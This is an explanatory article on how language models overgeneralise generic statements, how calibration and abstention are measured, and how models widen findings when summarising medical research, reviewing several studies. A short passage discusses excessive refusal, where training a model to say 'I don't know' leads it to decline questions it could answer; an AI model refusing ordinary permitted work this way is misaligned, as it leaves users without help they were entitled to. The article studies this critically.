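# Calibrated abstention and overgeneralisation in language models

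## What overgeneralisation, calibration and abstention mean

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which have two faults that can mislead users. They overgeneralise, meaning that they assert or accept a claim broader than the evidence supports, often by treating a pattern that usually holds as one that always holds. They also answer confidently when they should say "I don't know". Research on confident wrong answers relies on the ideas of calibration, which is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right, and abstention, which is declining to answer for lack of knowledge or information.

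Suppose a user asks a model whether all birds fly, whether a particular species of rail flies, and when a retired district surveyor has her birthday. The rail is a small, flightless bird that lives on one remote island, and almost nothing in print mentions either it or the surveyor. The model replies that all birds fly, that the rail flies, and that the birthday is 14 March.

The reply about all birds is too broad. Penguins and ostriches do not fly, and adding "probably" would not help, because "all birds probably fly" is still a claim about all birds. A correct reply has to make a narrower claim, such as "most birds fly".

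Most birds fly, so a model with no information about this species of rail has a decent reason to guess that it does too. The problem is that the model states the guess as fact. "Probably, since most birds do" would have been a reasonable reply, even though the guess is wrong.

If a model has no reason to favour 14 March over any other date as a person's birthday, its chance of being right is about 1 in 365, or 0.3%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that for each person there are 364 times more incorrect birthday claims than correct ones. Even if the model accurately reported its confidence as 0.3%, the date would be worthless to the user. The model should give no date, or give a less exact answer if it has learned enough to support one, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30".

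These errors often occur together. Answering "14 March" without qualification is both overconfident and unwarranted, and treating "all birds fly" as true could easily lead a model to its unqualified reply about the rail. Distinguishing the errors is still useful because a developer has to fix each one differently, by getting the model to narrow its claim, lower its confidence or withhold its answer.

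### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and writes by choosing one token at a time according to those probabilities. Truth affects the probabilities only through the training text, so a false sentence that closely resembles that text can be probable.

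In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant. Fine-tuning continues the training on example instructions paired with suitable responses, which human annotators or other models write. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, people or other models score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. According to *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), models learn to refuse during post-training. Developers can therefore teach a model to say "I don't know", but they can also teach it to say so too often. Outsiders have trouble checking how a given developer trained its model because most of these datasets are proprietary, as von Recum and colleagues point out.

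A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model produces. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but mention that the term is also commonly used for any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. If a model outputs 14 March as the surveyor's birthday without any basis, and the date happens to be right, the statement is a hallucination only under the second definition. The user still had no more reason to rely on it than on a wrong date.

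### Generics and universal claims

"Birds fly" is a generic, a general statement that has no quantifier (a word such as "all" or "most") and tolerates exceptions. A single exception makes the universal claim "all birds fly" false. Leslie's *Generics* distinguishes generics from other general statements by their lack of a quantifier. In a test from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, a speaker asked how many ravens are black can reply "all ravens are black" or "most ravens are black", but "ravens are black" does not answer the question.

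A generic does not simply mean "most", as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females lay them. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although roughly one tick in a hundred does, and they reject "humans are right-handed" although more than nine in ten are. "Books are paperbacks" is false, yet it becomes true if "usually" is added. "Dogs are mammals" seems to require that every dog be a mammal. These sentences have much the same grammar, so readers have to judge how many exceptions to expect from what they know about ducks or ticks. Training text likewise contains "birds fly" and "dogs are mammals" in the same form, so a model has to get the difference from the rest of what it has learned.

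Generics also support default reasoning, which connects the question about all birds to the question about the rail. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) describes this as drawing a plausible conclusion from a rule that has exceptions, and withdrawing it if the case proves exceptional. In its stock example, "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" support the conclusion that Tweety flies. Someone who then learns that Tweety is a penguin, and that penguins do not fly, drops the conclusion but keeps the rule. Deductive logic does not allow this withdrawal, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity.

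If all birds fly and the rail is a bird, it follows that the rail flies. A report that the rail cannot fly would contradict those premises, whereas under the generic "birds fly" the rail would only be an exception. A model that treats the generic as a universal claim therefore gets the general statement wrong and also becomes overconfident, because it turns a provisional guess about every unfamiliar bird into a certainty.

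### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 taken as the model's probability that its answer is right. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, collects many ways of getting this number. Researchers can calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own tokens, ask the model to state a percentage, or draw several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree. These methods can give different figures. Confidence in this sense is also separate from tone, since a model can write "it certainly flies" when its token probabilities are spread over several answers.

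A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. If only 60% of them are right, the model is overconfident. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because no one can tell from a single right or wrong answer whether 80% was the correct confidence.

A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still overgeneralise. If 95 of the 100 bird species on a list can fly, a model that answers "it flies" every time with 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 95% of the time. Yet it is wrong about all five flightless species, and as confident about them as it is about a sparrow. The model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. If the same model is given a list of island species, half of which cannot fly, it is still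 95% confident but only 50% accurate. Good calibration on common cases can thus become gross overconfidence on unusual ones.

### Abstention, and reasons for it

The plainest form of abstention is saying "I don't know". Wen and colleagues also describe partial abstention, in which a reply both declines and answers, as in "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be…". They represent the decision as a number from 0 (the system returns its answer) to 1 (it abstains fully), with partial abstention in between. They class ignoring the question or changing it without saying so as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention.

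The survey's main contribution is a framework that groups the reasons for abstaining under three headings:

- The query. Some questions have no good answer for anyone as they stand. "What causes the symptoms?" is incomplete, and nobody can know what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. Others come with a document that does not contain the answer, or that conflicts with what the model learned in training.
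- The model. The question has an answer, but this model is unlikely to produce it. The survey's example is the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, a person about whom the model has little information.
- Human values. The request may compromise safety, privacy or fairness, or it may treat the model as a person, as in "Can you promise to keep my secrets?"

A question about the surveyor's birthday can fall under any of these three categories. If several people share her name and the user has not said which one is meant, the query is ambiguous. If a local archive records the date but the training text did not, the model lacks the information. If she is a private person who would not want a stranger to have the date, human values are the reason not to answer.

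Wen and colleagues then score each heading from 0 to 1: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values. The system abstains if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, a rule chosen by the system's designer combines the scores, perhaps with a weighted average or a cut-off. Most real questions fall in this middle region. A guess that the rail flies might score 1 for answerability, 0.9 for confidence and 1 for values, and the designer must decide whether 0.9 is enough. The framework is useful for organising the reasons to abstain, but it settles few cases. It also shows why confidence alone is not enough to decide when to abstain. They note that answerability is hard to capture as model confidence, and a model can be quite confident in its answer to an unanswerable question.

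### Policy refusal

The survey uses "abstention" for all of these reasons, including harm. The narrower sense, declining for lack of knowledge or information, leaves out most of what falls under human values. In a policy refusal, the model declines because the request counts as not allowed, whether or not the answer is known. Other researchers draw much the same line. von Recum and colleagues separate "cannot" from "should not", and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates knowledge-based from safety-based refusal. OpenAI also makes this distinction in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The first draft lists "Protect people's privacy" apart from the default behaviour "Express uncertainty" (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*). The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty among the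 ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, and reserves refusal for specific categories of instruction (OpenAI, 2025).

A user often cannot see this line. If a model answers the birthday question with "I can't provide that information," it may have learned no date, or it may have learned one but its training discourages giving out personal details. The taxonomy of von Recum and colleagues has a category for each case, "Training Data Limits" and "Privacy", and both can apply to the same reply. They gave up on making their categories mutually exclusive for this sort of reason. For example, a model that cannot produce images has two separate grounds for declining a request for an explicit image.

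The requests can look as similar as the replies. Son and colleagues built pairs of prompts from shared templates. One template asks how to find a target's phone number, and the two prompts in a pair need to differ only in the target's name. If the target is a fictional person, no number exists, but if the target is real and sensitive, the model should decline on privacy grounds.

Models do not always say why they refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by whether the reply cites a lack of capability, a policy, an ethical objection or no reason. The paper covers only harmful requests, where the user can often guess the reason. After a harmless question about a birthday, a refusal without a reason leaves the user unsure whether to add detail, look elsewhere or drop the matter. Researchers who count refusals by their wording may also mistake a refusal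 caused by a privacy rule for evidence that the model abstains when it lacks knowledge.

### How the two failures connect

The pattern "birds fly" may lead a model both to give a wrong answer about the rail and to be highly confident in it. The user then gets no warning from the confidence score when one is needed. If confidence always fell when a model applied a familiar pattern outside its range, overgeneralisation would be fairly easy to manage, because a developer could let the model answer about sparrows and hold back its answer about the rail. Can a measure of confidence reveal that a model has applied a common pattern too broadly?

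Even if it can do so only some of the time, developers still have to decide what to train. They can reward "I don't know" in reply to questions about obscure birds, such as rare rails, or the birthdays of retired surveyors. But the model may then give the same reply about sparrows and the birthdays of famous people. This would be excessive refusal, which means declining a question that the model would have answered correctly or a request that it should have met. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues observe, but nobody would use it. The practical question is whether training can correct overgeneralisation without making the model refuse too much.

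## Do language models treat generic statements as universal claims?

Frequency alone does not determine whether people accept a generic statement. They accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female", even though only female ducks lay eggs.

People may accept a generic when the property is more common in the kind than in its alternatives. A mosquito is more likely to carry malaria than a randomly chosen insect is, which would explain why "mosquitoes carry malaria" sounds true although few mosquitoes do. But *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. Most bees in a colony are sterile workers, so a bee is more likely to be sterile than another insect is, yet "bees are sterile" is not an acceptable generic. Psychologists have therefore proposed further influences, such as whether the property is characteristic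 of the kind (as laying eggs is for ducks) or striking and dangerous (as carrying malaria is).

Someone can accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "all ducks lay eggs" without contradiction, because a generic leaves the proportion open. In *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011) asked adults to answer yes or no to statements with "all", with "some" and with no quantifier. The adults accepted "all ducks lay eggs" on about half of the trials. Those who had just judged that male ducks do not lay eggs still accepted it on almost 20% of trials. Psychologists call this the generic overgeneralisation effect, the tendency to accept a false universal claim because the matching generic is true. An earlier experiment by Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues, in *Do ducks lay eggs?*, found the same pattern, with people overwhelmingly judging the generics true and the universal claims true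 less often.

The drop from half to a fifth suggests that many participants had overlooked the males, but ignorance cannot explain the remaining fifth. Leslie proposes that generics are the mind's default way of generalising, so people asked about "all ducks" sometimes answer the easier question about ducks in general. Memory errors fit this account. In an experiment described by Sutherland, Cimpian and colleagues (2015), children and adults who had to remember invented facts such as "all bees have five eyes" tended to recall them later as generics.

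Participants who agree that "all ducks lay eggs" may be using "all" loosely rather than making a mistake about ducks. They may take the sentence to mean that every species of duck lays eggs, or they may take "all ducks" to cover only the ducks that could be expected to lay, much as "everyone has arrived" covers only the invited guests. The sentence is true on either reading, so a model's agreement with it may not be a mistake about ducks either.

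### Tests with "all" and "every"

In *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ralethe and Buys (2022) tested language models by having them fill in a blank before a generic and recording the quantifiers they supplied. They reported an overgeneralisation effect, but they counted "some" as evidence of it. Allaway and colleagues object that "some ducks lay eggs" is true, so a model that supplies "some" has not overgeneralised. They ran a similar test on BERT and three related models, counting only "all" and "every", and still found an effect.

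Their main study used larger models and began by collecting exceptions. GPT-3 completed prompts such as "Generally, birds can fly. However, some birds cannot fly. These include:", and GPT-3.5-Turbo then discarded completions it judged false. The remaining exceptions ranged from penguins to birds with a broken wing. Some were wrong, because only about 89% of the statements GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled true were true in a check against human judgments.

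Allaway and colleagues then tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. They gave each model a generic with a blank before it, as in "[blank] birds can fly", and asked for the five best quantifiers, in ranked order. The ranked list stood in for a group of human participants, because repeated runs of one model gave nearly identical answers. They counted a generic as overgeneralised if "all" or "every" appeared anywhere in the list. The test covered 10,488 generics about animals, first alone and then with an exception: "Birds can fly. However, penguins cannot fly. Therefore, [blank] birds can fly."

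This way of counting can overstate how often models treat generic statements as universal claims. English has only a handful of common quantifiers, so a model that has already listed "most", "many", "some" and "few" may add "all" just to reach five. The models could also have used adjectives, as Allaway and colleagues point out, and often did, but a high score on this test still does not mean that the model would assert "all birds can fly".

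A second test, closer to the human experiments, used pairs of separate prompts such as "All birds can fly. Yes or no?" and "Penguins cannot fly. Yes or no?" for 1,000 of the generics. A model was counted as overgeneralising if it answered yes to both. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 by then, so the test covered only three models.

The effect appeared on under 10% to over 90% of the generics, depending on the model and which of the two tests was used. The two GPT models did fairly well on the yes-or-no questions, rejecting the universal claim and accepting the exception for 71% of the generics. They accepted the universal claim and rejected the exception for only about 2%, possibly because they did not know about the exception. Allaway and colleagues report that these cases made up about 7.5% of the universal claims the GPT models accepted. This implies that the models accepted the universal claim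 for roughly 27% of the generics, and both the claim and its exception for about 25%.

Llama-2 rarely accepted both statements, but it got only 26% of the generics right. It rejected both statements for 40% of them and gave no recognisable yes or no for another 19%.

Stating an exception in the fill-in test should make "all" less likely. It did in GPT-3 and, by a large margin, in GPT-4, but "all" and "every" became more common in GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2. In people, exceptions reduce overgeneralisation but don't eliminate it.

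The difference may be partly due to which phrases the models could produce. GPT-4 often qualified the generic with words such as "only female" or "only fertile". It produced 1,505 modifiers of more than one word, compared with 617 from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 629 from Llama-2. BERT and related models can put only one word in the blank, so they cannot answer "not all". For these models too, the effect grew when the prompt stated an exception. A model may therefore register the exception but have no good way to express it in the blank.

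The wording of the question also mattered. Allaway and colleagues rephrased the 1,000 generics as questions, such as "Can all birds fly?", and again tested them with and without an exception. The exception reduced overgeneralisation in both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the rise in GPT-3.5-Turbo was specific to the fill-in test. Llama-2 still overgeneralised more with an exception, but it answered yes to only 10% of the plain generics, so it was probably failing to handle the questions at all.

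All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are poor estimates of how a current assistant would answer. The design problems would affect a test of any model.

### Applying a generic to one animal

A model can also treat a generic statement as universal without using the word "all", for example by inferring from "sheep have horns" that a particular sheep must have them.

Allaway and colleagues tested this with invented words, so that the models could not rely on what they had learned about real animals. Given the premises "sheep have horns" and "a Yeb is a sheep", for example, the models had to say whether "a Yeb has horns" logically followed. The conclusion does not follow, because the Yeb might be an exception, although it would be a sensible guess. Some versions added an exception that had nothing to do with the Yeb, such as sheep whose owners had removed their horns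 for safety. The table shows how often each model answered that a conclusion followed.

| Model | "A Yeb has horns", no exception stated | "A Yeb has horns", exception stated | "A Yeb does not have horns", exception stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 94.4% | 16.4% | 44.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 88.5% | 11.6% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.5% | 72.7% | 3.7% |

When no exception was given, all three models nearly always treated the generic as a claim about all sheep. On control questions with the same wording but explicit quantifiers, where the right answer was often no, GPT-4 was correct 93.2% of the time and GPT-3.5-Turbo 82%, so the models were not simply ignoring the word "logically".

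When told about hornless sheep, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly stopped concluding that the Yeb had horns. A strictly logical model would not conclude that the Yeb had no horns either, since the exception shows only that not all sheep have them. But GPT-3.5-Turbo drew that conclusion in 58.2% of cases, overgeneralising from the hornless sheep it had just read about instead of from sheep in general. Allaway and colleagues suggest that this is partly excusable because people in conversation mention facts that are relevant, so a remark about hornless sheep may hint that the Yeb is one of them. Human reasoners are also sensitive to which exceptions they hear about, and how many.

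Kirkpatrick and Sterken studied the same kind of inference in 28 models, the newest of which were versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both answered about 96% of questions correctly on 15 patterns of default reasoning that logicians regard as uncontroversial. The 28 models averaged 87% when the premises included an explicit statement that the individual in question was an exception, but only 59% when the exception was a different individual, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In that pattern, for example, if heavy blocks are on the table, and blocks A and B are heavy but A is not on the table, it is still reasonable to infer that B is.

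Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested whether the models read generics as universal claims by asking whether "Chuck is cute" deductively follows from "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". The correct answer is no, but it becomes yes when the first premise is "all cats are cute". On average, the models were right about 25% of the time with the generic and about 75% of the time with "all". Since they could only answer yes or no, they must have answered yes about three-quarters of the time in both versions, so adding "all" made almost no difference. In three other patterns that mentioned no exceptions, the rates of yes answers for the generic and "all" versions were also within five percentage points of each other.

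This result has several possible explanations. The models may have read "cats" as "all cats", or they may have ignored the word "deductively" and answered whether the conclusion was reasonable. Some may have tended to answer yes, a possibility that Kirkpatrick and Sterken raise. The control questions in the Yeb experiment make it less likely that GPT-4 ignored the logical wording, but they don't establish this for all 28 models.

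Asking the models to reason step by step often lowered their scores. Those that had scored above 75% lost 11 percentage points on average, although both versions of GPT-4o improved. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers of three models and found that one recurring error was treating exceptions as refuting the generic. Reading a generic as universal can therefore make a model reject a true statement as well as accept a false one.

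### The quantifier that fits best

Researchers can also study this through the probabilities a model assigns to words, without asking it questions. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2024) did this with three models from the Mistral family, putting "all", "most" and "some" in turn before a generic and measuring how well each model predicted the rest of the sentence. For "tigers have stripes", it compared the probability of "stripes" after "all tigers have", "most tigers have" and "some tigers have".

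The measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, averaged over the tokens that express the property:

H = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of those tokens, and tᵢ is the i-th token. The quantifier with the lowest average surprisal fits best. If a model gives "stripes" a probability of 0.4 after "all tigers have" and 0.2 after "most tigers have", the surprisals are 0.92 and 1.61 (using natural logarithms), so "all" fits better.

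Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues applied this measure to generics that people had written on websites and on Reddit. "All" and "most" were each the best fit for about 40% of them, and "some" for about 18%. The measure appears to be informative, because it usually recovered the quantifier when the original sentence had one.

The 40% for "all" is not an error rate, because some of these generics have no exceptions. "Omnivores eat both plants and animals", for example, is true by definition. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues think overgeneralisation may account for part of the figure, but say they would need more detailed labels to confirm it.

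A later study, *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026), gives a firmer hint. It repeated the measurement with six open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 84 sentences from psychology. Only 12 of the sentences are close to definitions, such as "ants are insects". Most of the others, such as "cars have radios", clearly have exceptions, and some are plainly false. Yet "all" was the best fit for between 37% and 71% of the sentences, depending on the model. "All" did tend to go with the more common properties and "some" with the rarer ones, so the models were not choosing at random, but they seem to use "all" too readily.

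Surprisal measures only how likely the words are, and language models are trained on text in which universal claims are scarce. In *MGEN* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2025), a collection of generalisations from web pages and academic papers, generics outnumber sentences with "all" by about 38 to 1. A model has been trained on far more sentences like "tigers have stripes" than like "all tigers have stripes", and what it learned from the generics may affect the probabilities it assigns to the universal claims.

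### How newer models judge generics

Abassy and colleagues also asked twelve models to rate generics directly, to test whether the models' ratings depend on the same considerations as people's. The twelve were the six small models, four larger ones (including GPT-4.1), and two recent reasoning models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash.

Their starting point was a rule that Ryu and colleagues (2022) had fitted to human ratings of generics that describe a feature of a kind:

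A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is how acceptable people find the generic, on a scale from −3 to +3. P is prevalence, the percentage chance that a member of the kind has the property. C is how strongly the property distinguishes the kind, on the same scale as A. For "ducks lay eggs", participants estimated P by judging how likely a duck is to lay eggs, and C by judging how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck.

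The last term makes prevalence matter less when a property is distinctive. If C is 0, raising prevalence from 10% to 90% raises acceptability from −1.41 to 1.79. If C is 3, the same change raises it only from 1.77 to 2.57. A generic statement can therefore be roughly as acceptable for a rare but highly distinctive property as for a common but undistinctive one.

The twelve models broadly followed this rule. Both prevalence and distinctiveness made them more likely to accept a generic, and distinctiveness usually mattered most when the property was rare, as it does for people. This pattern was weaker in the models than in people, and often too weak to be statistically significant in an individual model. For the sentences from psychology, the two factors explained 55% of the variation in people's ratings and between 3% and 42% in the models'.

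Most models were also more likely to accept generic statements about properties that they rated as characteristic of the kind. Most of the larger models, like people, rejected "Canadians are right-handed" even though they judged right-handedness to be common. How striking a property was had little effect. The models judged carrying malaria to be alarming, but this did not make them more likely to accept "mosquitoes carry malaria". People may not differ much in this respect, because recent experiments have found that danger affects human judgments only for properties of middling prevalence.

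In almost every model, the strongest influence was whether the model rated the statement as factually accurate. Abassy and colleagues found further support for this in the six small models. They identified a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to its accuracy ratings, and pushed the activity along that direction while the model processed a generic. This raised the model's rating of the generic far more than an equal push in a random direction did.

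Whether a model judges a generic to be accurate depends on whether it allows for exceptions. When the small models explained their ratings, "all", "implies all" and "generalization" were among the expressions that most distinguished rejections from acceptances. This suggests that the models sometimes rejected a generic because they read it as universal, an error that also appeared in the step-by-step answers Kirkpatrick and Sterken examined. The reverse problem may arise with scientific writing. According to research that Abassy and colleagues review, models rate generics about scientific findings as more credible and more widely applicable than people do.

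The ratings show that newer models' judgments of when a generic is acceptable are fairly close to human ones. But they cover only sentences without a quantifier, so they do not measure how often GPT-4.1 or Gemini-3.8-Flash would accept "all ducks lay eggs".

### Belief, loose reading or wording

Missing knowledge was not the main reason that the GPT models accepted false universal claims in the yes-or-no test, because they seldom denied the exceptions to the claims they accepted. A model that accepted "all ducks lay eggs" because it had learned something false about ducks should also deny that male ducks are an exception. Some of the contradictions between their answers could be noise, however. Allaway and colleagues ran these models at a temperature of 0.9, which keeps a good deal of randomness in the choice of words. A model about equally likely to answer yes or no to "all ducks lay eggs"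 might have answered yes on one run and no on the next.

A loose reading of "all" would explain the contradictions better. A model can accept both that all ducks lay eggs and that male ducks do not if it takes "all ducks" to mean every species of duck. In the control questions, GPT-4 could usually apply the strict meaning of "all" to invented kinds in a logic exercise. It may still have used the looser meaning for ordinary sentences about animals, as people seem to. A researcher could test this by asking whether every individual duck, male or female, lays eggs. The model should answer no if it had been reading "all" loosely, but still answer yes if it has a false belief about ducks.

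Some of the effect comes from the prompt. Rewording the question reversed the influence of exceptions on GPT-3.5-Turbo. When Kirkpatrick and Sterken rephrased the problem about the heavy blocks, the models' results remained almost perfectly correlated (0.99) after small changes, but there was no correlation after one rewording. Leidinger, Van Rooij and Shutova (2024) found that models' judgments about generics often shifted when the prompt included unrelated examples, or even examples that supported the generic. A percentage from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model understands "all".

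For the older GPT models, a loose reading and sensitivity to wording together explain the results better than a false belief does. A developer would therefore achieve little by teaching such a model that male ducks do not lay eggs, because it usually gives the right answer already when asked. The model needs to use that knowledge when it writes the general statement. A user who reads "all ducks lay eggs" cannot tell that the model would have mentioned the males if asked, and may apply the sentence to a male duck.

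## Overly broad conclusions in summaries of research

When a model summarises a study too broadly, the study's narrower claim is already in the prompt. Missing knowledge therefore cannot explain the error, though it might explain why a model agrees that all ducks lay eggs.

Suppose that 62% of the 80 night-shift nurses in a trial slept longer after a week of light therapy. A summary can widen this finding by changing the tense. "Nurses in the trial slept longer after light therapy" describes the 80 participants, whereas "light therapy helps nurses sleep longer" is a generic claim about nurses everywhere. A summary can also drop a quantifier or a limiting phrase. Shortening "62% of night-shift nurses slept longer" to "nurses slept longer" hides the 38% who did not and includes nurses who work by day. Or a summary can turn a description into a recommendation, changing "the nurses slept longer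 after light therapy" to "hospitals should offer light therapy", even though the trial did not measure cost or side effects.

These broader sentences could all be true. Light therapy could help nurses in general sleep longer even if it did nothing for 38% of this sample. But someone who reads only the summary cannot tell whether the evidence comes from 80 nurses or 80,000, or which nurses it covers.

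### How often summaries widen a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Four of the models were among the most widely used in January 2024, and they tested the other six in March 2025. Of the summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full-length medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and half from journals that cover many sciences, such as *Nature*.

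Two experts read the conclusions in each original and each summary. They coded a text as "generalised" if it contained at least one generic, one result in the present tense or one recommendation, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know where the summaries came from, recoded 100 of the texts. Agreement was high, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.95 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

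The models received up to three prompts. The simple prompt only asked for a summary. The systematic prompt added the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved accuracy in an earlier study of other tasks. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many of each model's summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. Only 20 of the original abstracts contained one.

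| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
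| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that the three worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These percentages are increases over the originals. The figure was 20 for the originals, 46 for DeepSeek with the simple prompt (26 more) and 93 for Llama with the accuracy prompt (73 more).

In one summary, Llama 3.3 described the drug dulaglutide as an effective and safe treatment for improving blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. The original conclusion was that two particular weekly doses had worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The summary left out the doses, the duration and the placebo, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

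Recommendations were a small part of the problem in the four older models, the only ones for which Peters and Chin-Yee give a breakdown. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo added a generic to 51 of its 200 summaries and a recommendation to five. It removed a recommendation in seven.

### Comparison with human summaries

For the 100 full-length articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that medical experts wrote for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. These human summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a generalised conclusion. The summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly more likely to contain one, with odds ratios of 6.72 compared with the articles and 4.85 compared with the human summaries.

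The authors describe the second figure as "nearly five times more likely", but it is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20% of the human summaries contained a generalised conclusion, their odds would be 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21, or a 55% chance. The models would then produce such conclusions a little under three times as often as the experts.

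The combined figure also hides large differences between models. Relative to the human summaries, the regression coefficients imply odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo in one condition, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Four of the six sets of model summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, so the combined figure of 4.85 mostly reflects that older model.

### Prompts, temperature and newer models

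Across the abstract summaries, asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9 compared with the simple prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, producing fewer generalised conclusions when asked for accuracy. The systematic prompt made no significant difference compared with the simple prompt.

Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to a finding in psychology that people told not to think of something think of it more, but they did not test the idea. Asking a model to avoid inaccuracies is also not the same as asking it to preserve a claim's scope, since a model can widen a claim without making it false. That could explain why the prompt failed to help, but not why it made the summaries worse.

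Temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, had a larger effect. At 0, a model almost always picks the most probable token. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, so Peters and Chin-Yee recommend 0 for important work. But Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From 'May' to 'Is'* that always choosing the most probable token made models more likely to change how certain a finding sounded, mainly by making it sound more certain. A low temperature may therefore keep a claim narrow but remove hedges such as "may". The two experiments used different models and tasks, so it is unclear whether one setting has both effects.

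Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. With the simple prompt, the number of generalised conclusions rose from 51 for Llama 2 to 89 for Llama 3.3, and from 19 to 31 to 40 across the three Claude models. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, producing fewer than GPT-4 Turbo. The Llama comparison is the best controlled because both models ran at the same temperature through an API. Peters and Chin-Yee used the other newer models through public websites, whose settings are undisclosed.

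They also recommend Claude for summarising science, because none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the number of generalised conclusions from 20 to 40, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064).

### Why a model might widen a claim

In *Generalization bias in science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022) argue that many scientists themselves have a generalisation bias, an unconscious tendency to extend results further than the evidence warrants, for example from samples of Westerners to all people. Peters and Chin-Yee's counts imply that 88 of their 100 abstracts from the multidisciplinary journals already had a generalised conclusion, although some of these conclusions may have been justified.

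In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models learn to overgeneralise from scientific texts that do the same. Peters says the models do more than repeat scientists' overgeneralisations, because many of the original texts had none and the models introduced them in the summaries. The *Journal Watch* comparison supports him, because human experts summarised the same articles without significantly broadening their conclusions. Training on scientists' prose could still be the cause, but the summaries would be unfaithful to the articles even so.

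Post-training is another possible cause, because the people who score a model's responses may prefer those that sound helpful and widely applicable. This would fit the decline in newer models, but Peters and Chin-Yee did not test it.

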